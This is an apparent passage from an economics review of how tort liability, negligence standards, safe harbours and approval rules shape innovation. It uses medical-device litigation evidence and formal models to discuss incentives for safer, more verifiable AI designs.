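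Acemoglu and Lensman leave payments collected after a disaster out of their analysis. They expect such payments to work much like a tax on use, but doubt that a government would collect them, since by then every firm that could stop using the technology would have done so. This objection seems weaker against tort law, because injured people sue for compensation whether or not the payment changes what anyone does next.

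The disagreement with Gans is mostly about facts. He accepts that if researchers can discover harms in the laboratory, there may be good reason to delay adoption while they look. Developers find some failures of AI systems in testing, and users find others later. A verifiable design should increase the share that testing can find, so we would learn more by waiting, and liability's ability to deal with unknown harm would matter less.

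### Penalties, approval and the incentive to look for harm

Requiring approval before sale is a common alternative to making firms pay for harm afterwards. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, compare the two when a firm must pay for research before knowing whether the result will be beneficial or harmful. Any policy that punishes harmful results makes research less profitable, which they call average deterrence. It may also steer a successful inventor toward less harmful uses of the discovery, which they call marginal deterrence. These two effects correspond roughly to the rate and direction of research.

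A penalty can vary with the harm, while approval is a yes or a no. If penalties have no upper limit, Immordino and colleagues therefore never recommend approval. They would leave firms alone when harm is unlikely and use penalties otherwise. The answer changes when a firm cannot owe more than its profit. Suppose a beneficial innovation is worth four times the firm's profit to society, a harmful one costs society as much as the firm's profit, and investigators find proof half of the time. Their formulas then give these results:

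- If the chance of harm is below 40 percent, the government should not intervene.
- Between 40 and 57 percent, penalties work best.
- Between 57 and 81 percent, penalties do as well as a lenient approval system, which admits anything not proved harmful.
- Above 81 percent, the government should admit only what it can confirm is beneficial.

In the model, approval is better than penalties at every level of risk if a harmful innovation would cost society at least three times the firm's profit. For AI, this suggests using liability for moderate harms, such as a mistaken refund policy, and requiring approval where the risk is a disaster that no company could pay for. The model's best penalty schedule charges nothing for mildly harmful uses, to keep research profitable, and a great deal for worse ones. Courts awarding compensation case by case would probably not reproduce this schedule.

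Unlike these models, *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) lets the firm choose how hard to look for harm before selling its product. The firm divides its resources between developing the product and investigating its dangers. A regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if it has proof of harm, and may also have the power to ban the product without proof.

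They find that whenever the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, the firm does not investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator leaves a product on sale while its harm is unknown, so the firm gains nothing from finding evidence and risks a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown harm. The firm could avoid the ban by showing that the harm is tolerable, but the fine needed to make the regulator investigate properly would then take all its profit.

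Getting firms to investigate therefore means accepting worse decisions from the regulator. In one set of examples, a product is worth 2 to society before any harm, and half of that is profit. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40 percent of its resources on investigation, but under the best workable rules it spends nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, the ideal is 43 percent, and the best workable rules get the firm to spend 38 percent by allowing bans without proof and keeping fines below profits.

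Competition can make firms investigate less. In another example, a firm without rivals would put 47.5 percent of its resources into investigation. Two firms racing for the same market put none of their resources into investigation if resources largely decide who wins. If luck plays a bigger part, each puts in up to about 30 percent, and together they are slightly more likely to uncover the harm than the single firm.

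Liability resembles the fines in this model, since a court also needs proof of harm. The car engineers who worried that discussing a safety improvement would help plaintiffs faced a similar problem. But Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that a firm cannot easily modify after discovering the harm, such as asbestos or lead paint. An AI developer that finds a fault can often retrain the model or add a safeguard, in which case investigating lowers its future liability. They also cite Shavell, who found in 1992 that strict liability does motivate firms to acquire information when they can get a conclusive answer at a fixed cost. The problem is therefore likely to be most serious for faults in the architecture itself, which require an expensive redesign.

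### Safety knowledge that rivals can use

Liability makes a firm count the harm it causes, but it does not correct a second market failure. Other firms can use the knowledge from a firm's research without paying for it, which economists call a spillover. If one developer finds a better way to check a chatbot's answers against their sources, and its rivals copy the method, their customers suffer fewer injuries too. The inventor saves only on its own lawsuits, so it spends less on this research than would be best for everyone. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that innovation in general usually receives too little reward, and that overly strong AI regulation makes the shortage worse.

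*It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) studies how to correct both failures at once. Two polluting firms are liable for the damage they cause, and each can research cleaner technology. Part of each firm's research also benefits the other firm. Liability alone leads each firm to pollute the right amount given its technology, but to do too little research. Adding a research subsidy equal to the other firm's benefit produces the best outcome, under either strict liability or negligence.

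For two identical firms, the subsidy is α/(1 + α) of the cost of research, where α is the share of knowledge that spills over. The government should pay a third of the cost if half of the knowledge spills over, but only about 1 percent if 1 percent does. The right subsidy therefore depends heavily on how much safety research spills over between AI developers, which probably differs between a published proof method and an unpublished training technique. The calculation leaves out competition for customers, which gives a developer a further reason to hold back on research if it expects its discoveries to help a rival win sales.

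Subsidies are harder to set when firms differ. In a worked example with a 1 percent spillover, research costs one firm 100,000 per unit and the other 200,000. The first should receive a subsidy of 1,990 per unit and the second 980, because the first firm's discoveries help a rival whose research costs more. A government that cannot tell the firms apart has to offer both the same subsidy. Endres and colleagues show that neither strict liability nor a negligence rule based on emissions alone can produce the best outcome when the subsidy is uniform.

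A rule called double negligence can work, under which a firm escapes liability only if it meets both an emissions standard and a technology standard. In the example, the government pays both firms 980 and sets both standards at the level that is best for the low-cost researcher. That firm earns about 466,000 by complying and 443,000 by not complying, so it complies. The high-cost firm would earn 313,000 by complying but 369,000 by ignoring the standards and paying for its damage, so it ignores them. Both firms then do the right amount of research, though with other costs one of them might choose wrongly.

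An AI version of this rule would shield developers from liability if their systems met both a safety standard and a standard for how easily outsiders can check them. Developers that found verifiable designs too expensive would pay for the harm they caused. But someone would have to decide what the best developers could achieve and write it into the standards, which would give up part of the advantage of liability, that it lets firms choose their own designs.

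## Does it matter whether the rule is strict liability or negligence?

Once a firm takes the care that the law requires, preventing further accidents saves it money only under strict liability.

Suppose an AI system that recommends drug doses injures 100 patients a year, and each injury costs $100,000. A filter that blocks suspicious doses would cost the developer $2 million a year and prevent 60 of the injuries. A new architecture that calculates doses from rules a pharmacist can inspect would cost $3 million a year and prevent 90. Suppose also that courts treat a developer as careful if it uses the filter or something safer.

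| $ million a year | Safeguard | Remaining harm | Developer pays under negligence | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| New architecture | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The architecture is best for society because it has the lowest total cost of safeguard and harm, at $4 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both, so it chooses the architecture. Under negligence, it chooses the filter, because the filter costs $1 million less and the developer would not have to pay for the 30 extra injuries that the architecture would have prevented.

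Under negligence, a well-informed court could require the architecture, and developers would then make the same choice as under strict liability. But someone has to invent it first. If a developer expects courts to raise the standard as soon as a safer design exists, inventing one would increase its costs from $2 million to $3 million a year. Under strict liability, the same invention would save it $2 million a year.

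### A better filter or a better architecture

Economists have studied this problem mostly for pollution, where the end-of-pipe fix may be a scrubber that cleans a factory's exhaust. Endres and Friehe (2013) show in *Led on the Wrong Track?* that strictly liable polluters choose the kind of technical change that is best for society. Under negligence, polluters may do too much or too little research and may also do the wrong kind.

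*The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) models a firm that can research either better scrubbing or a cleaner production process. In the model, courts require the amount of scrubbing that minimizes the sum of scrubbing costs and harm, and they adjust this requirement when technology changes.

A simple version of the model holds the firm's output fixed. A factory produces 8 tonnes of pollution. Removing x tonnes costs x²/2 million dollars, and if n tonnes escape they do n²/2 million dollars of harm. The cheapest combination is to remove 4 tonnes, which costs $8 million and leaves $8 million of harm. Research could either halve the cost of scrubbing or halve the pollution that the process produces. Before the cost of the research, the firm would save:

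| | Cheaper scrubbing | Cleaner process |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.3 million | $12 million |
| Negligence, with a standard that courts update | $0.9 million | $6 million |
| Negligence, with a fixed duty to remove 4 tonnes | $4 million | 0 |

Under strict liability, the firm's savings equal society's savings. Under negligence, if courts update the standard, the firm gains little from cheaper scrubbing because courts respond by requiring more of it. According to Endres and Friehe, the firm's only reason to invest in a cleaner process is that courts then require less scrubbing. If the standard is fixed, the firm researches cheaper scrubbing and ignores the cleaner process.

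For an AI developer, the scrubber corresponds to an output filter and the process to the model's architecture. If courts ask only whether the developer had a filter, the developer has good reason to make filters cheaper but no reason to change the architecture.

Updating the standard may not help much either. In the pollution example, courts relax the scrubbing requirement because each tonne does less harm when fewer tonnes escape. But each wrong drug dose injures a different patient, so the hundredth does as much harm as the first. If the cost of filtering depends only on how many errors the filter catches, courts would keep requiring it to catch the same number. The developer would gain nothing from an architecture that makes fewer errors, unless it made fewer than the filter was required to catch.

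A new design can also change both the risk of injury and the cost of preventing it. *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law* (Jacob, 2015) finds that strict liability is better than negligence for such "double-impact" innovations, especially when research mainly reduces risk. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* (Jacob, 2011), which also modeled the spread of new technology, found one exception, in which negligence did better if the regulator moved first and the innovation mainly made prevention cheaper. That exception is more applicable to a cheaper filter than to a safer architecture.

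Strict liability may also help safer technology spread. Endres and Friehe (2011) find that polluters have the right incentive to share it under strict liability but too little under negligence, at least when the technology makes each further cut in pollution cheaper.

Liability has these effects only if firms can pay damages. In *Large-Scale Risks and Technological Change*, Jacob and Spaeter (2016) study a strictly liable firm that can switch to a safer but more expensive technology. They find that switching leads the firm to take full account of the risk only if it has enough capital.

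### What negligence does better

Even with the new architecture, the system in the drug-dose example causes 10 injuries a year. Suppose the developer earns $3.5 million a year from the system before safety costs, and hospitals and patients gain another $2 million. The system is worth keeping because its total benefits of $5.5 million exceed its costs of $4 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $500,000 a year and withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would earn $500,000 a year and keep offering it, even if required to use the new architecture.

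Endres and Friehe find a similar effect in their pollution model when technology is fixed. A monopolist already produces too little, and strict liability makes it produce even less, so negligence often does better. They prefer strict liability because of its effect on research.

*Torts v. Technology* (2016) defends American courts' use of negligence as the usual standard, arguing that it spares innovating firms potentially ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about. That protection matters most for new designs because they have the shortest safety record.

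Strict liability may also prevent the use that would reveal whether a new technology is dangerous. In Goeschl and Pfrommer's (2015) *Learning by Negligence*, the keenest user of a technology might gain $100 from it and each further user $1 less. If precautions cost $80 per user and expected compensation is $60, nobody adopts the technology under strict liability or learns whether it is safe. Under negligence, users who take the precautions owe no compensation, so the 20 keenest adopt it. If their experience shows that it is harmless, 100 people can use it without precautions in the next period, for a total gain of $5,000. If there is an even chance of that outcome, the expected gain is $2,500, which is more than the $1,200 of expected harm from the 20 early users.

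The people injured during this experiment receive no compensation, which is a serious objection to it. Goeschl and Pfrommer also find that strict liability is better when some people would find the technology worth using even if they had to pay for its harm. Existing chatbots probably meet that condition for many tasks, but an untested verifiable architecture might not.

Negligence has a further advantage when rivals can copy safety research. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) finds that copying distorts research less under negligence than under strict liability, if the required care is close to the best level achievable given this copying. A plausible reason is that each firm must meet the standard whether or not others can copy its method. In the subsidy model with hidden research costs, Endres and colleagues also rank ordinary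 negligence above strict liability under modest conditions.

Work on AI itself gives strict liability less support than the pollution models do. In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) model a robot that operates itself in some conditions and needs a human driver in others, and research expands the conditions in which it can operate itself. Either rule leads the manufacturer and the driver to take the right amount of care, but the monopolist manufacturer may do too much or too little research under any combination of rules. In a later version, Langlais and Li (2025) find that strict liability for both parties never dominates the other combinations. However, the research in these models makes robots more autonomous, which is different from making them easier to check.

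### Why unusual designs can lose in court

Senate negotiators want AI firms to owe a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Courts that apply such a duty often judge a firm's care by what the rest of its industry does.

In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Parchomovsky and Stein argue that this reliance on custom taxes inventors and subsidizes imitators. They imagine a physician, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilize the heads of car-crash victims. Her method permanently injures 2 percent of patients, while the customary one injures 5 percent. Doctors who use the customary method can defend it as normal practice, but those who use Jane's may have to pay whenever it fails. If an injury costs $1 million and courts always decide this way, Jane's method costs a doctor an average of $20,000 per patient in damages and the customary one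 costs nothing. Under strict liability, Jane's method would still cost $20,000 but the customary one would cost $50,000, so doctors would have a reason to switch.

Parchomovsky and Stein expect inventors to respond by making small improvements to conventional technology, though they think a large enough advance would probably still reach the market. In AI, the conventional approach might be an opaque model with filters and a standard set of tests. A developer with a different architecture could then have more trouble showing that it took normal care, even if its product injured fewer people.

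They propose that courts either stop giving custom special weight and compare costs and benefits directly, or give worthwhile innovations the same status as custom. The first remedy would make trials less predictable, because custom gives judges and juries something definite to compare a defendant's conduct with.

US product liability already contains part of the first remedy, because the safer alternative in a design claim need not be one that most of the industry has adopted. Once one developer sells an affordable verifiable design, the risk of liability shifts to conventional products. How far this offsets the incentive to follow industry custom depends on how readily courts accept an alternative. Product liability comes close to strict liability if they accept one easily, but it works more like negligence if they demand extensive proof, and an injured person may then be unable to afford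 the case.

### Would a safe harbour freeze research?

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a standard set in advance. Endres and Friehe describe a limited version in Germany's Environmental Liability Act. When the cause of damage is uncertain, the law presumes that a plant capable of causing it did so, but the operator can rebut this by showing that the plant complied with regulations.

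Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that such protection is useful when courts make mistakes. Suppose a safe product has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident, courts wrongly find its maker negligent after one accident in five, and damages are $200 million. The firm then expects to pay $2 million in damages even though it was not negligent. If it would otherwise earn $1.5 million from the product, it won't sell it, however much the public would have gained.

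A regulator could examine the design beforehand and exempt it from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour a full exemption if the regulator never mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one, or if even unsafe designs without precautions do more good than harm. Otherwise they would let people sue firms that comply, but for lower damages. They suggest a full exemption might suit vaccines but would not suit aircraft.

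Firms in their model choose whether to enter the market and whether to take a known precaution, but they cannot invent a new one. When firms can invent, the wording of the safe harbour can determine which invention saves them more. If the safe harbour protects any factory that removes 4 tonnes of pollution, cheaper scrubbing saves the firm $4 million and a cleaner process saves nothing, as in the earlier calculation. If it protects any factory that releases no more than 4 tonnes, cheaper scrubbing still saves $4 million, but the cleaner process saves $8 million because the factory no longer needs a scrubber.

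A safe harbour that lists approved filters and tests would therefore tend to keep AI research on today's methods. One that sets a maximum rate of harmful errors would let developers qualify with a new architecture, if someone can measure the rate reliably. Neither gives developers a reason to do better than the standard. Regulators could tighten the limit as technology improves, but developers that expected this would gain less from their own inventions. Outside inventors might gain more, since a stricter limit would bring them customers.

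### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Either rule can apply to the developer, the deployer or both. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The main alternative is to hold responsible the doctor, lawyer or engineer who relied on the AI. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two approaches.

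In their model, an expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option is worth V to the expert, but with probability q it does harm H to someone else and the expert suffers a reputational loss of d. The expert can first buy advice from an AI system. With probability p, the advice rests on accurate information and is correct. Otherwise the system is hallucinating, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can check the advice at a cost k, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise p, but the expert cannot see whether it has done so.

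One of the paper's examples sets V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, k = 0.2 and m = 0.8. If the expert is liable, the expert uses the AI in the way that is best for society, given its reliability:

- When p is below 14 percent, the expert avoids the risky option.
- Between 14 and 89 percent, the expert checks any advice in favour of the risky option.
- Above 89 percent, the expert follows the advice without checking.

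However, the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it cannot charge for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in reliability, but the expert in this example follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

The better rule therefore depends on how reliable the technology already is. Under the paper's formulas, it is better to make the expert liable when existing technology gives a p between 14 and about 65 percent, and the developer liable above that. For example, if p starts at 80 percent, a liable developer raises it to 89 percent, which is worth more than the expert's checks. Developer liability is always better for low-risk activities, which are worth doing on average even without the AI's advice.

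De Chiara and colleagues treat the ease of checking as fixed, but it can be varied in their formulas. If p is 50 percent and the expert is liable, a design that exposes 90 percent of hallucinations instead of 80 percent is worth about 7 percent more to the expert. If the developer is liable, the expert never checks, so the improvement is worth nothing to the expert. Deployer liability can therefore create demand for verifiable designs, while developer liability rewards accuracy.

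Easier checking can also make a developer less careful. An expert with more reputation at stake may check the advice even when the developer is liable. If those checks catch 80 percent of hallucinations, the developer gains only a fifth as much from preventing one as it would without them, so it may invest less in reliability than is socially optimal.

The trade-off between the two rules disappears if buyers can observe p. A liable expert will then pay more for a more reliable system, so the developer has the right incentive to improve it. A retrieval-grounded system might help buyers come closer to observing p, since a hospital can estimate how often the system is wrong by checking a few hundred answers against their sources.

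The paper also considers a compromise in which the developer is liable if the expert checked the advice, and the expert is liable otherwise. This encourages checking and keeps some pressure on the developer to improve the AI, but the expert must be able to prove they checked. It can also lead experts to check only to escape liability, even when checking isn't worthwhile. And once the AI is reliable enough that experts stop checking, the developer is never liable and has no reason to improve it further.

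## What did liability do to medical device research?

Most of the large-scale evidence on liability and research comes from the American medical device industry. Its firms patent heavily, patients often sue them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps records of new devices and of the injuries that follow. In four studies, Galasso and Luo examined what happened when doctors had less to fear from lawsuits, when a materials supplier had more to fear, when the public became afraid of CT scanners, and when device makers themselves were sued. The results differ considerably, largely because the party that faced the cost could not always make the device safer.

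### Caps on malpractice damages

Many US states cap the damages that an injured person can win for pain and suffering, as distinct from medical bills and lost wages. A cap makes a malpractice suit less costly for doctors. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that caps led to fewer new medical devices, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits had been holding them back.

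The study covers 1985 to 2005, when 25 states changed their rules on caps. Sixteen introduced a cap and kept it, while the other nine changed their rules more than once. Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose a state went from 100 device patents a year to 95 after introducing a cap, while states that kept their rules the same went from 100 to 110. The cap's estimated effect would be a fall of about 14 percent, from the 110 patents the state might have had without the cap to the 95 it had.

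Galasso and Luo (2016) estimated a 14 percent drop in device patents in the working-paper version, and their later review gives 15 percent. For the median state without a cap, a 14 percent drop meant about four fewer device patents a year out of 28.

Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors buy some devices partly to avoid lawsuits. Even insured doctors have this motive. One study they cite found that the average physician spends 50.7 months, about 11 percent of a forty-year career, with an unresolved malpractice claim. Monitors and tools that make a difficult delivery safer are therefore worth more to doctors who expect to be sued. A cap on damages reduces demand for such devices, but it also makes doctors more willing to try riskier devices that might help patients more. In theory, then, patenting could have risen or fallen.

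The pattern across specialties fits this explanation. Patenting fell much more in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics, where the estimated effect was small and could have been due to chance. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall after caps, so a general decline in local invention is an unlikely cause. The result also held without the five states that had the most device patents, and without the ten largest patent holders. Neither the most valuable nor the least valuable inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, declined significantly. The decline was mainly in inventions of middling value, and it may have mattered less to patients than one would expect from a 14 percent drop.

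Galasso and Luo did not sort the patents into safer and riskier devices, so they inferred the lost demand for safety from where patenting fell. But patenting could also have fallen because device sales did. Another study they cite found that heart patients became about 5 percent less likely to have a major procedure after their state introduced a cap. Fewer procedures would mean fewer device sales, probably in the same specialties where doctors had most feared lawsuits.

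The fall came mainly from inventors who lived in the state that introduced the cap. This is also puzzling, because a device company can sell in every state, so a cap in one of them should hardly change its plans. Galasso and Luo trace a sizable part of the fall to practising doctors who invent devices themselves and face malpractice suits in their own work. Doctors are in roughly the position of an AI deployer, since they use the technology and can be held liable for the harm. But few AI deployers build their own models, so the effect on AI research could be smaller than 14 percent even if the same reasoning applies to AI.

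### Five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw joint implants. The FDA approved its product in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but several years later they began to see implants breaking apart and patients losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Because Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer used in the implants. In all, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 suits.

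DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from that material was a few thousand dollars. If that revenue was $5,000, the material went into 100,000 implants, and DuPont would have had to charge $400 for each five-cent piece to cover its legal costs.

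US law already protected DuPont, because courts do not normally hold the supplier of a sound material liable for what a buyer makes from it unless the supplier helped to design the product. But DuPont still had to go through the lawsuits to get that protection, so H, the expected cost of an injury, includes the cost of defending cases that the company wins.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, amid similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others required buyers to cover any legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so. According to Brookings, an executive at the device maker Medtronic said some manufacturers also refused to supply integrated circuits for implants.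 The shortage affected products as different as sutures, pacemakers and heart valves.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on research by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where failures and lawsuits against the makers could have reduced research directly. The numbers are in the working paper, Galasso and Luo (2019). Before 1990, a typical category of implant technology produced 0.52 fewer patents a year than a typical non-implant category. From 1990 to 1995, the non-implant categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so with the same gap the implant categories would have averaged 1.54. They actually averaged about 0.98, or 36 percent less. The shortfall grew each year as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

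Most of the fall in implant patents came from a drop in research rather than from companies moving their researchers to other devices. When Galasso and Luo left out every patent holder that worked on both implants and other devices, the estimated loss shrank only from 0.56 patents a year to 0.46, so switching explains at most about a sixth of it. The loss was somewhat smaller for the six largest patent holders, which may have found it easier to reassure suppliers or buy abroad.

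Hospital records show no significant fall in implant operations relative to other procedures, which is evidence against the idea that frightened patients caused the fall in patenting. Foreign implant makers faced the same American patients and courts, but they could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, and their patenting held up better. Both findings suggest that the shortage of materials was an important cause, if not the only one.

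Research on the polymers did not slow down, even at DuPont, because suppliers earned nearly all their money outside the implant market. Supplier liability instead reduced research at the suppliers' customers. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, though this does not fully count the injuries some of them would have caused.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It exempts suppliers of raw materials and components from liability for implants if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case early, before legal costs mount. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it five times and won each time.

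Four or five years after the Act, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It never rose above that level to make up for the fall, so the missing patents were lost, not just delayed. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also been finding other suppliers and offering them better protection.

### Are AI developers in DuPont's position?

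A developer of a general AI model resembles DuPont in some ways. It may supply thousands of deployers, many of them start-ups that could not pay damages for a serious injury, and it may know little about how each one uses the model. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might withdraw from the riskiest uses. If patients could sue the developer whenever a small medical software firm went bankrupt, the developer might ban all medical uses. A start-up with a retrieval-grounded dosing tool would then lose access to the model along with careless competitors, because the developer could not easily tell them apart.

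But suppliers earned about 0.005 percent as much from implant polymers as from other industries, whereas selling access to models is a main business for many AI developers. So these developers are more likely to raise prices or exclude a few uses than to abandon their customers.

Model developers can also do more to reduce the risk than DuPont could. DuPont could not have fixed the jaw implant, since Vitek designed it. A language model may write the sentence that leads to an injury, and its developer can make such sentences more accurate or easier to check. A law that shielded every model developer from lawsuits would remove one reason to do so. The 1998 Act is narrower, and a developer that helped a hospital adapt its model might not qualify for protection under an equivalent rule for AI.

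### Scanners and the fear of radiation

Research on CT scanners changed direction sharply after 2009, but liability law was not the cause. No liability rule changed, and the courts cleared the manufacturers because hospitals had set the machines incorrectly. Instead, people came to see the scans as more dangerous. A Los Angeles hospital disclosed in October 2009 that it had given patients radiation overdoses, and the *New York Times* published over 20 articles on medical radiation in the next two years. In surveys, the share of patients who believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer rose from 3 percent in 2002 to 25 percent in 2010.

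Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents on limiting radiation with patents on other features of X-ray and CT machines. If the earlier gap between the two groups had persisted, each category of radiation-safety technology would have had 1.63 patents a year from 2010 to 2015. The actual figure was about 3.4, roughly 110 percent more.

That figure comes from only eight patent categories with 234 patents in total. It may also overstate the growth in safety research, because some of the researchers probably came from work on the other features. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the comparison with more distant technologies, such as ultrasound and implants, and found increases of 56 to 87 percent. When they also excluded every firm that worked on both scanners and implants, the increase was 36 percent. All of these estimates show an increase, but the doubling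 is the largest.

Some of the new safety features were quick, end-of-pipe fixes that didn't change how the scanner made its images. Manufacturers added displays of the radiation dose, alerts when a dose passed a set limit, and standard settings for certain scans. These features would have helped at the Los Angeles hospital, where staff had used the wrong settings without noticing.

Another, much deeper change was in how scanners built their images. For 30 years, nearly all of them had used filtered back projection, which is fast but needs a high dose of radiation to produce a clear picture. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, so it can work with much less radiation. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but had set it aside because it took about 45 minutes per slice of a scan, compared with 30 seconds for filtered back projection.

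After the scandal, all the major manufacturers brought iterative reconstruction back. It could cut the radiation dose by up to 90 percent, but it was still slower, and its images were worse for some uses and looked smooth and artificial. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. This was an integrated change, and customers accepted a product that was worse in some respects because it was safer. Of the 66 CT applications to the FDA after 2010 that included the method, 38 mentioned dose reduction, compared with none of the 118 applications without it.

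Hospitals' purchases fit this account. Hospitals and clinics spent more on safer versions of high-radiation equipment even as they used it less. The number of high-radiation scans and similar procedures fell by about 20 percent relative to procedures with little or no radiation, yet hospitals and clinics became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

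The FDA wrote to the industry association recommending alerts and better training, so some of the quick fixes may have been due as much to the regulator as to customers. Computers had also become far faster since the 1970s, which made iterative reconstruction more practical. General Electric and Siemens were including it in their products by 2010, so they had probably started work on it before the publicity.

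Publicity may have had such a large effect because a much safer method already existed. In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, greater fear of a product increases research overall only if the product can be made much safer. If existing products are already about as safe as science allows, greater fear mainly discourages research on riskier ones. AI developers would likewise need a workable verifiable design to turn to.

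### Seven years in court

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied what happens when patients sue the device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading firms across about 2,100 types of device from 1995 to 2020. For each firm, device type and year, they recorded whether the firm applied to the FDA to sell a new device and whether it was fighting a mass lawsuit over that type. Sixteen of the firms faced such lawsuits, which involved only 28 types of device but included more than 215,000 individual cases.

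In a year without a lawsuit, a firm had a 37 percent chance of applying to sell a new device in one of these categories. During a lawsuit, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. It stayed low until the suit ended, typically after seven years, and recovered from about the second year afterwards. The estimated fall was about 8 points for firms that won and 24 for firms that lost, but neither figure differed clearly from the fall for firms whose suits were settled or still pending.

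Applications stayed low throughout both short and long suits, which suggests that firms were waiting for the suit to end. If they had only needed time to develop a safer device, they would probably have launched it once it was ready, even in the middle of a long suit. Galasso and Luo think firms feared that a redesign would help plaintiffs argue that the old product was defective, and people in the industry told them the same. Car engineers described this fear in the 1990s, and it seems to have delayed new medical devices for years.

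The effect did not spread far. Other firms selling the same type of device also applied less often, but their applications fell less. Defendants did not cut back on closely related devices, and they applied slightly more often for more distant ones within the same medical specialty. Their patenting did not fall and may have risen, so research continued during the lawsuits, but fewer of its results reached patients.

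Lawsuits are not random, so something else, such as bad publicity, could have both attracted lawyers and discouraged new products. When Galasso and Luo compared only devices in the same very narrow technical class, the estimated fall shrank to about 10 percentage points and became less certain. Their sample also consists of large firms that can survive a long court case. It would not include a firm like Vitek, so the study is a poor guide to how lawsuits affect start-ups.

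### Hidden reports and the Riegel ruling

Lawyers search the FDA's public database of injuries and malfunctions for products to sue over and patients to represent. But between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file some of their reports as summaries, which it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way, compared with 8.2 million in the public database. Few people outside the agency knew about the programme until Kaiser Health News revealed it in March 2019.

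This allowed Galasso and Luo to compare problems that lawyers could see with problems they could not. An extra 1,000 public reports about a firm's device in a year raised the chance that the firm was fighting a mass lawsuit over it by about 0.4 percentage points, equal to the average chance across all devices. An extra 1,000 hidden reports made no difference, though they were about as serious. Of the hidden reports, 39 percent involved an injury or death, about the same share as in the public database.

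A liability rule may therefore have little effect when injuries are not publicly known. If only the developer and the deployer know that an AI system has given dangerous advice, H may be close to zero under any liability rule. Publishing incident reports could raise H without changing liability law, though Galasso and Luo warn that it might also make doctors and manufacturers less willing to report problems.

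The Supreme Court changed the risk of lawsuits more directly in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The FDA reviews the riskiest devices in full, using clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. For most other devices, it does a lighter review, checking only whether they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The Court held that patients cannot use state law to challenge the aspects of a device, usually its design, that the FDA has approved in a full review. Patients can still bring such claims over devices that have had only the lighter review.

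After the ruling, mass lawsuits over fully reviewed devices became less common relative to those over high-risk devices that had received the lighter review. The remaining suits no longer seemed to reduce the number of new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that these suits were more often about manufacturing defects, which give a firm less reason to hold back a new design. But the estimate for the years after 2008 is imprecise, and an effect as large as the earlier one is still barely possible.

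Galasso and Luo also used the hidden reports and the ruling to isolate changes in litigation that were unrelated to a firm's plans for new products. These estimates confirm that lawsuits reduce applications, but they put the fall in the probability of an application at more than 100 percentage points. That is impossible, so the estimates are evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

Until *Riegel* in 2008, it was unclear how far federal law protected device makers from state lawsuits, and the protection does not cover devices that have had only the lighter review. Most of the caps in the damage-cap study applied to all injury claims, so they may have reduced device makers' own liability too. Galasso and Luo assumed that device makers were already protected, so that caps could affect research only through doctors. If the caps did reduce device makers' liability, higher liability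 would still have encouraged research, but partly through its direct effect on device makers.

### Did the lawsuits make devices safer?

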